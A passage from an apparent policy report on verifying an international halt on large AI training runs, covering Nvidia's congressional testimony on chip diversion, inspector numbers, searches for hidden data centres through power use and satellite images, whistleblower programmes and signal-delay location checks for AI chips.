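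### What Congress learned from Nvidia

Nvidia's leaders could not supply a full count either when congressional committees questioned them under oath in December 2026. Jensen Huang, who was chief executive throughout the period of the sales, did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Tim Teter, the general counsel responsible for export compliance, answered "Every one? No" when committee staff asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold (Bardella, *THE AGENDA*, 2026).

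Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwells as a sign of smuggling. The source is a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). That tolerance may be reasonable for a company dealing with a customer that owns tens of thousands of chips, but it is high for a halt. Fifty Blackwells are equal to about 125 H100s, which is nearly eight times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring and enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

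The interviews also raised doubts about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The company and the joint statement both say June 2025, but Teter said he gave the instruction in October. He indicated that Nvidia may not have passed it on to the server makers who supply customers in Southeast Asia. That could help explain how the GB300s arrived in November, although Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. A government that ordered a halt would have to send its instructions directly to every server maker and distributor.

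In 2025, Huang denied that there was any evidence of chip diversion. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after Huang's interview, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion. In his prepared statement, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

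House Democrats are also asking whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Teter testified that he asked BIS enforcement officials about the case, and they reportedly told him that sharing information would be "highly unusual". Regardless of what the inquiry finds, Nvidia was counting chips it had sold, at a customer it had an interest in keeping. Officials could use a seller's records and staff in an inventory, but they would need their own inspectors to count the chips.

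### How many inspectors

BIS has very few people for such work. In mid-2025 it had six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia. If each visited one site every working day, they could make about 1,500 visits a year. Epoch AI's "Other" category contains 3 million H100-equivalents. At 1,000 per site, those would fill 3,000 sites, and the six officers would need two years to visit them all. At 100 per site, there would be 30,000 sites and the visits would take twenty years.

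An inspection would often take longer than a day, and some sites are easy to miss. But most of the world's AI chips are in very large data centres, where a permanent team could check thousands without travelling. Governments could also borrow accountants, who already visit warehouses to check their clients' stock, and police or tax officers, who could learn to read a serial number and run a test program. The expense of these visits is one reason for interest in chips that report their own location.

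Hiring and training would take time, so a government with few inspectors would have to choose its targets carefully. A random sample of chips would send most inspectors to hyperscalers, which hold most of the chips. Officials could instead divide the declarations into groups and sample more heavily among resellers, recently founded cloud companies and owners whose lists did not match their landlords'. They would then have to weight the results to estimate how many chips were missing overall.

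### When the inspectors are foreign

American officials needed local help even in a friendly country, and they visited Megaspeed with Singapore law enforcement officers. An international halt would require much more intrusive visits between rivals, because Chinese and American inspectors would have to enter data centres in each other's countries. Scher and Thiergart expect the need for access to make monitoring politically difficult, but they note that it is easier when a few countries have most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together received 82 per cent of the computing power added since 2022.

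The MIRI draft combines mandatory reporting with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits made when another government suspects a violation. These inspections can cover a building missing from the declaration, which checking a sample of declared chips would not. But someone must first have a reason to suspect that building, and the host government may delay the visit by disputing that reason. The draft also lets the United States and China collect their own evidence, so that neither has to rely on an international agency.

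Inspectors and their hosts would argue constantly over secrecy. Inspectors need to identify and count the chips, but they do not need to see a company's code, its customers' data or its models. The host could cover screens, escort the inspectors and supply approved equipment for reading serial numbers. The inspectors would then worry that this equipment might give false readings. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but think that preventing superintelligence justifies that risk.

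The list of chips is sensitive too, because it would give a rival the location and size of every large cluster. Cryptography could protect part of it. The host would combine each line with a secret random number, put the result through a one-way mathematical function, and give the inspectors only the output. The inspectors would then choose lines at random, and the host would reveal them along with their random numbers. The host could not change a line after submitting the list without the inspectors noticing. But the inspectors could not compare the hidden lines with Nvidia's sales records, which is one of their best ways to find omissions.

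Military sites are the hardest case because governments will not want foreigners to see the AI chips that their armed forces and intelligence agencies have. One solution would be to move those chips to a monitored building, or to replace them with processors that are not useful for training. Another is to let each state keep a fixed number of chips uninspected. How safe that is depends on the limit. 1,000 H100-equivalents would need at least about three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but could perform 10²⁴ in 12 days. Inspectors would also have no way to confirm that a closed base contained only the permitted number.

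Spot checks on sales records require less access to secret sites. Inspectors could draw serial numbers from the manufacturers' shipping records and search for them in every state's declaration, without following each chip through its chain of owners. If they drew 1,000 numbers from a record of 20 million chips and 20 appeared in no declaration, they would estimate that about 2 per cent of the chips, or 400,000, were unaccounted for, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 240,000 to 620,000.

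Checking declarations against the manufacturer's records can reveal omissions because the chip's present holder did not write those records. It works only if the manufacturer has kept honest records, and each side would have to open its own to the other. China would want access to Nvidia's shipping records, and the United States would want Huawei's. Some of the serial numbers missing from the declarations would belong to chips that owners had scrapped years earlier. For the rest, investigators would have a model, a serial number and perhaps the name of the first buyer, but no current address.

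## Searching for undeclared sites

When sales records don't show where chips are, investigators have to look for the buildings that house them. Working AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, and people have to install and repair them. The amount of evidence this leaves depends mainly on the size of the site.

### How much power a hidden cluster needs

An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. The rest of the server, the networking equipment and the cooling roughly double that, so a site needs about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Scher and Thiergart use 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and compare the total with the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. The factors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres imply between 1.5 and 1.7 kilowatts per H100 at peak.

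| H100-equivalents | Power if the chips are H100s | Power if they are B200s | Homes using as much as the H100s | Comparable building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 80 MW | 130,000 | Aluminium smelter |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 8 MW | 13,000 | Large factory |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 0.8 MW | 1,300 | Hospital |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 0.08 MW | 130 | Supermarket |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 0.01 MW | 20 | Restaurant |

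A cluster of 3,200 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. It would need about 4.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a medium-sized factory, though factories vary widely. Just 32 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and hardly anyone would notice the 45 kilowatts they would need.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so it needs a little over half as much power as an H100 for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 14 megawatts today could be replaced in three years by one that needs about 3.4 megawatts for the same computing.

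Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site uses 170 megawatts, before cooling, to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 for an H100. A search based on electricity use would therefore find Huawei's chips more easily than smuggled Blackwells.

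### Permits, grid connections and suppliers

Building a large data centre openly produces official documents. In the United States, the most useful is often the air-quality permit, which a data centre normally needs for its backup diesel generators. The permit shows the number and power of the planned generators. Backup capacity is often designed to match the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Gas turbines also need air permits, and the applications can include blueprints. Tax agreements with local governments sometimes name the owner.

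A site that needs several extra megawatts usually has to ask the electricity company for a bigger connection, so the company will have a record of the address, date and requested load. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centres. Governments could also get addresses through existing reporting rules, such as the European Union's for data centres of 500 kilowatts or more.

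Outsiders can see only some of these records. Local governments differ in what they publish, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that some construction information in the United States is not public. A government enforcing a halt could read the unpublished records, but it would find no new permit or connection request for chips installed in an existing building with spare power.

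Suppliers' order books can help with those cases. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about seven two-megawatt generators for full backup, as well as transformers and cooling equipment of the same capacity. An order of that size would justify visiting the buyer if it had no obvious use for the equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s would be harder to spot, because it would need only one generator of the kind that hospitals buy. Liquid-cooling equipment is a more specific clue, because some of the newest AI chips require it and few ordinary servers do, but many H100s are cooled by air and would not show up this way.

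### What satellite images show

Satellites can photograph almost any building, but analysts need a reason to look at it. Epoch AI usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

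Large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Substations are harder to recognise in countries such as China, where a plain rectangular building often covers the equipment. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to tell whether a site is operating and what kind of cooling it has.

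Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling units, which have to remove nearly all the heat the computers produce. They count the units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then multiply that by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power of the computing equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost exactly the same capacity.

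Most results are less precise. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the electrical power available to a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another once led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as servers use more power, but such buildings could still cool many of the chips sold before a halt.

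### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images can help researchers judge what is inside a data center they cannot visit. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, whose three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so it probably does not house powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

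Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving. They concluded that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026 and that the fourth would be operating by December.

Epoch AI could not see the chips, so it scaled the buildings' capacity down to about 76 per cent, the reported occupancy of racks in the area, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. It estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

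An interval that wide would be of little use to an inspector checking a declaration. If Huawei declared 100,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger but had 110,000, the images would be consistent with either number, and the extra 10,000 could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months. The estimate also depends on the chips being Huawei's. If the racks held B200s, the same electricity would support roughly three times as much computing.

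Horinger was never secret, either. Construction began after an official ceremony in October 2023, Huawei has published details of the servers, and Epoch AI used a local government notice to help date the fourth building. The study is good evidence that outsiders can estimate the size of a known site, but it provides little evidence on whether they could find one that its owner wanted to hide.

### How much public searches have found

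The share of the world's AI computing power recorded in public databases has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) used a catalogue of about 500 computing clusters, which covered roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's newer database of data centres covered an estimated 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and an estimated 46 per cent on 3 December 2026 (90 per cent interval: 30 to 79 per cent).

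These percentages are not detection rates, because nearly every owner in the database built openly, and most of the sites it leaves out are probably open too. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites that started operating in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States. It warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s, more than twenty times the number needed to break a 10²⁶ limit within a year.

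The missing small sites also affect the MIRI draft's forecast that authorities could register most chips quickly, which relies on a distribution of cluster sizes fitted to the data of Pilz and colleagues. If that catalogue left out small clusters more often than large ones, as seems likely, more of the world's chips are in hard-to-find places than the forecast implies.

Commercial researchers have mapped more Chinese data centres than the public databases have. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,000 data centres in China, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It covers data centres of all kinds, not only those with AI chips. The researchers found that earlier published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15, partly because the biggest tenant files no American-style annual report and several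 large landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. A government could buy such a dataset on the first day of a halt and use it to choose which buildings to visit.

### Would power lines give a large site away?

Scher and colleagues think large hidden data centres are unlikely because their power lines would be visible. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply such sites show up even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the line, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible from satellites.

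This is a strong argument against a secret site of 100,000 chips on open land, but it is weaker for existing industrial sites, where a transmission line would surprise nobody. Scher and colleagues recognise this and suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. There are few enough smelters for that to be practical, but far more factories use 14 megawatts.

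Some data centres also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts would run about 35,000 H100s. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a paper on finding covert AI sites through their electricity use, notes that a plant's energy balance can still provide evidence. Inspectors would compare the fuel the plant burned with the electricity it delivered to known users, though they would probably not be allowed to do this at a military base.

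The argument fails for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, because they consider its 6-megawatt draw too small for power monitoring to pick out. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, any of which could power several thousand H100s without a new power line. The MIRI draft likewise rates electricity monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. It rates satellite images as somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100.

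Stored chips, like those in the Hong Kong stockpile, would escape these searches. Ten thousand H100s in eight-chip servers come to 1,250 machines, which would fit in part of an ordinary warehouse. To train a model, the owner would have to move them somewhere with power, which would give investigators another chance to find them.

### The odds of finding a hidden network

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* also estimates how many random inspections it would take to discover a covert training project in the United States. The example project spreads many small groups of chips, called "islands", among ordinary businesses. An island of 16 chips could be at any of roughly 235,000 sites. This count excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines, on the assumption that their owners would already have declared them.

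If there were 130 islands, about 2,700 random inspections a year over the two years that the paper allows for the training run would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The islands would occupy about 0.055 per cent of the possible sites, so the formula for sampling declared chips gives a total of about 5,400 visits.

If the chips are H100s, 130 islands contain 2,080 of them. They could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years at the rate the MIRI draft assumes. A stricter limit makes the search much harder, because the cheater needs fewer islands. The last two rows of the table apply the same method to smaller networks.

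| Size of the covert run | Islands of 16 chips | Random inspections over two years for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| About 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 | 5,400 |
| About 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 48,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 223,000 |

With a limit of 10²⁶, the cheat would have trouble hiding the chips whether they were spread out or kept together. Spreading them out creates more places for inspectors to find, while putting all 2,080 in one place requires nearly 3 megawatts. The paper counts a building as a possible host only if its average load is more than five times that of the chips, and few buildings use 15 megawatts. With a limit of 10²⁴, the chips need only as much electricity as a restaurant uses, and inspectors would have to search almost every site on the list.

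The calculation optimistically assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. Two servers would be easy to miss in a large factory. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits in the first row, and even visiting every building once would not give them a 95 per cent chance in the last row. The government would also need legal power to search thousands of businesses that it had no reason to suspect. Finding one island would prove that somebody was cheating, but investigators would still have to question its operators and trace its suppliers to find the other 129.

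For larger sites, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, gives a judgement rather than a probability. It considers a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but warns that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden facility of that size, let alone one with 10,000.

The survey also uses production figures to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. It attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to specific companies. By its estimate, investigators would also trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be larger than that only if a known owner had secretly moved some of its own chips, which a government could order it to do. The limit has little practical use because a million H100s would need 1.4 gigawatts, and satellites would probably find a cluster that large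 long before investigators found it by counting chips.

### People who know about the site

Small sites are easier to hide from satellites than from the people who work in them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put such people at the centre of their plan. They propose six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually expose a violation even if the others failed:

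- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure properties such as a chip's power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' documents, public information and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to the methods on the list, because a determined state could get around them even if inspectors used them well. But the state would need help to do so. If it built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, for example, it might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

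The technical layers would do little to find chips already sold and hidden, because recording devices and sensors have to be attached to a cluster that inspectors already know about. As technical answers to secret clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory or building chips and servers that stop working when their owner breaks the rules, but they acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge. Immediately after a halt, governments would therefore depend mostly on the three layers that involve people.

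A whistleblower programme could offer money, anonymity and protection from the employer or the state. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false statements. They also want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence the employees. Scher and colleagues expect more people to come forward if national leaders present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

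The more people who know about a secret site, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 10 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is only illustrative, and a state would choose people less likely than average to talk. Still, large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

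A secret project could be much smaller. A technician can look after a few hundred chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that projects will need fewer people once AI systems can do research and engineering. They expect projects to still need some people, especially for construction and maintenance. Investigators might therefore learn more from electricians and cooling engineers than from AI researchers.

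Interviews can work even when nobody wants to confess, because colleagues who lie have to keep their stories consistent. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a country's own authorities for finding clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, far smaller than satellites can identify. Interviews may be less useful to foreign inspectors, because the host government might have prepared the people they talk to.

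Intelligence agencies can search without the host country's permission. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks, and they can start before a halt is announced. But a government that finds a site this way would have difficulty persuading others without revealing its source. Baker and colleagues note that third parties would struggle to check such evidence. Outsiders also cannot judge how small a site the agencies could find, because the agencies' abilities are secret.

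The three human layers are also not fully independent, because a state that trusted its secret to twenty carefully chosen people would weaken all three at once. If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a site, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. The combined chance would be lower if the layers tended to fail together.

### Tracking chips and searching buildings

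Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, mainly because clusters too small to find could train a large model together. Tracking chips would also spare inspectors from visiting all the data centres that do other work. Scher and Thiergart add that fewer than 20 factories make the silicon for AI chips, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere. They still recommend monitoring data centre construction.

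The advice to watch factories is sound for chips that have not yet left them, but it helps less with chips already sold, because it cannot show where past production went. If governments began tracking chips only after ordering a halt, they would need to search buildings for those they could not trace through sales records.

Even incomplete sales records can greatly narrow the search. Suppose 5,000 H100s disappeared after a reseller delivered them in one province. Running together, they would need about 7 megawatts, so investigators could start with buildings in that province that use at least that much, then ask local electricity companies which had increased their consumption since the delivery. If none had, the chips might be in storage, in another province or split among several smaller sites, and investigators would next question the reseller's drivers.

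## Having installed chips report their own location

Investigators would have much less searching to do if installed chips could report their own location. Several researchers and members of the US Congress want exported AI chips to confirm their location after sale, and Nvidia already offers its customers a tool for this. Most of the proposals cover chips not yet sold. If a halt began without a register of chips, the method would help only to the extent that it worked on those already installed.

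### Timing a signal

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a request. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it to identify itself. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time between request and reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, the figure used in *AI Compute Governance*, a LessWrong post on locating chips. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of total delay.

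Suppose a cloud company declares a server in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip that answered is then within 200 kilometres of Singapore, though a cautious official might allow 300 because radio is about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre. The chip cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there through fibre would take about 20 milliseconds. With replies to several landmark servers, officials can narrow the location to the area within range of all of them.

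A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If network congestion delays the reply to 25 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows to 2,500 kilometres and the circle includes Hainan, even though the server is still in Johor. *AI Compute Governance* identifies such congestion as a source of false alarms. Officials can reduce the problem by sending many requests and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time.

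For the same reason, an owner can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that an owner who slowed the replies on purpose would produce a suspiciously large circle, perhaps covering the whole globe, which could prompt an investigation. The article adds that advocates do not simply use GPS because satellite signals often fail to get through data centre walls and are easier to fake.

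### What CSET found

The most careful assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. They compared five ways of checking where an exported chip is:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, signal delay and inferring a location from the networks a chip connects to.

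They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal delay met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between the two remaining methods, inspection and signal delay, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. That strongly favors signal delay for an export office as short of inspectors as BIS. But the comparison measures value for money, and a halt can fail because of a few thousand chips that the cheaper method misses. CSET itself wants inspectors to follow up leads from signal delay.

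CSET is less enthusiastic than its ranking suggests. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial", and it warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that earlier discussion neglected. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the method would deter. Another shortcoming is its imprecision. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London.

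This is often good enough for export control, which depends on whether a chip is in Malaysia or in China. Enforcing a halt requires knowing which building the chip is in. If a company moved 5,000 declared chips to a secret site across town, their replies would look much the same as before. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, so a declared cluster could answer every request on time while training a forbidden model.

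The method also reveals little about chips that are being shipped or warehoused, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The H200s stored in Hong Kong, for example, would have sent no replies.

### Updating chips already sold

Supporters of the method say it could work on older chips. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip). The chips already have the parts that communicate with the network, and according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself.

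A demonstration supports Petrie. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers ran the method successfully on H100s, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud. It also cites an IAPS estimate that a full system could take as little as six months. Redesigning a chip, by comparison, takes two or three years.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from 2024, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports that IAPS has also estimated that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are consistent only if the first was for a system that was much smaller or borrowed most of its servers. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of the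 about $620 billion that the world's AI chips would cost to buy.

It is unclear which chip models an update could reach. Nvidia's tool relies on attestation, a signed statement in which a chip identifies itself, and Voltgrid News reports Nvidia's position that only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips support it. This seems to conflict with the H100 demonstration. Most likely, older chips can sign a reply but protect the process less well. Webull's *Nvidia (NVDA.US) plans to introduce chip “location tracking” technology* describes Blackwell's attestation as more secure than that of the two previous generations and says Nvidia was studying whether to adapt the tool to older chips.

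Whether the update works on Hoppers matters a great deal for a count, because Nvidia had shipped 4 million of them outside China by October 2025, equal to about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. If it works, most of Nvidia's installed stock can use it, but if it doesn't, inspectors must account for those 4 million chips by other means, along with the A100s. Other designers' chips would need their own updates. Google and Amazon could probably write them for their chips, which are mostly in their own buildings, but only Huawei could write one for Huawei chips.

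### Chips that do not answer

A software update can make a chip report its location only if someone installs it. Nvidia's tool began as optional software for customers who wanted to monitor their own machines, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which relied on unnamed sources. An H100 that never gets the update will keep training models as before, and the owner of a smuggled cluster would be very unlikely to install it.

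Some honest owners cannot take part either. Armed forces, banks and research laboratories may run "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so a distant server cannot time replies from their machines. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for these places. Inspectors could also put a timing server inside the building, but they would have to go there to install it and then make sure that nobody moved it, and they could read the chips' serial numbers on the same visit instead.

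A chip's failure to respond can still be informative if officials know which chips should respond. IAPS wanted to combine signal delay with a central chip registry for a similar reason, and CSET recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location even when the chip changes hands. After a halt, the makers' shipping records and the owners' declarations could serve as a rough first version of this registry.

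Suppose the records list 20 million chips and 98 per cent of them report from roughly the right place. Officials could set those aside at first and concentrate on the other 400,000. Most of the chips that didn't report would be in repair shops, warehouses, air-gapped rooms or landfill. Hidden chips would also be among the 400,000, unless somebody had faked their location reports. A government looking for 3,200 H100-equivalents would still have a long list to check, but it would be one fiftieth as long as the original.

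A government can pressure reluctant owners by making the update a legal condition of keeping the hardware. Chip makers can't do this, and their main leverage is over future sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The threat of losing partner status is useful while customers are waiting to buy the next generation of chips, but it would be much weaker in a halt that also stopped new deliveries.

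States may also refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia executives in 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20. Beijing is unlikely to let an American company's software report on computers in China unless a treaty gives it something in return, such as equal access to replies from chips in the United States. Each side would also want a say in who ran the landmark servers. CSET proposes having a trusted third party certified by BIS run them, which would avoid a conflict of interest for chip makers but would not satisfy China.

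### Whether the key can be trusted

The method assumes that only the real chip can sign with its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. Petrie thinks this would be hard because the key is tiny and part of the silicon, so removing it takes highly specialised tools. But a state that had spent billions of dollars on a secret programme could afford them, and it could keep the chips in its own laboratories for as long as it liked.

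The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than checks designed into the hardware, but argues that they are a strong deterrent for large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but weak if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a cheat needs only 32 chips.

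Faking a reply is also useful only to an owner who has to show that a chip is in a particular place. A smuggler with undeclared chips can leave them disconnected. A state that has declared a cluster and then wants to use it elsewhere has more reason to fake replies, because inspectors will expect those chips to respond.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips again with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A worldwide system would need to be nearly as accurate across millions of chips, because misidentifying one in 10,000 would produce 2,000 errors in a check of 20 million. Officials can recognise a fingerprint only if somebody recorded it earlier, when the chip was known to be genuine. For most chips already sold, they would have to take that first reading during an inspection.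 The fingerprint could then make later inspections less frequent.

The remaining option is to add secure hardware to existing machines. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such devices would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. If all 20 million chips were in eight-chip servers, technicians would have to retrofit 10,000 servers every working day to finish in a year. They could work only on servers that someone had already found, so a retrofit would help monitor declared chips but would not locate the others.

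### The argument over feasibility

The American chip industry has resisted mandatory location checks since Congress began to consider them. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the proposed tracking rules "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA called the rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

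Nvidia's engineers seem to have had fewer doubts that chips could be tracked. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, described his technical discussions with the company to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

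Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his claim would be thin evidence on its own, but there is other evidence. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged that a system for sending limited data, including location, would be technically feasible to develop. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

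The SIA's objection that the technology is "untested" is stronger. Nobody has run such a system across millions of chips belonging to thousands of owners, some of them hostile. Trade groups wanted proof that it worked at global scale before Congress required it, which the CAIS Action Fund calls a Catch-22 because no one will deploy it at that scale without a requirement. Critics have other complaints, including the cost of compliance and the loss of privacy under permanent tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using the server. The second point is right, but a government enforcing a halt would still want to know the location.

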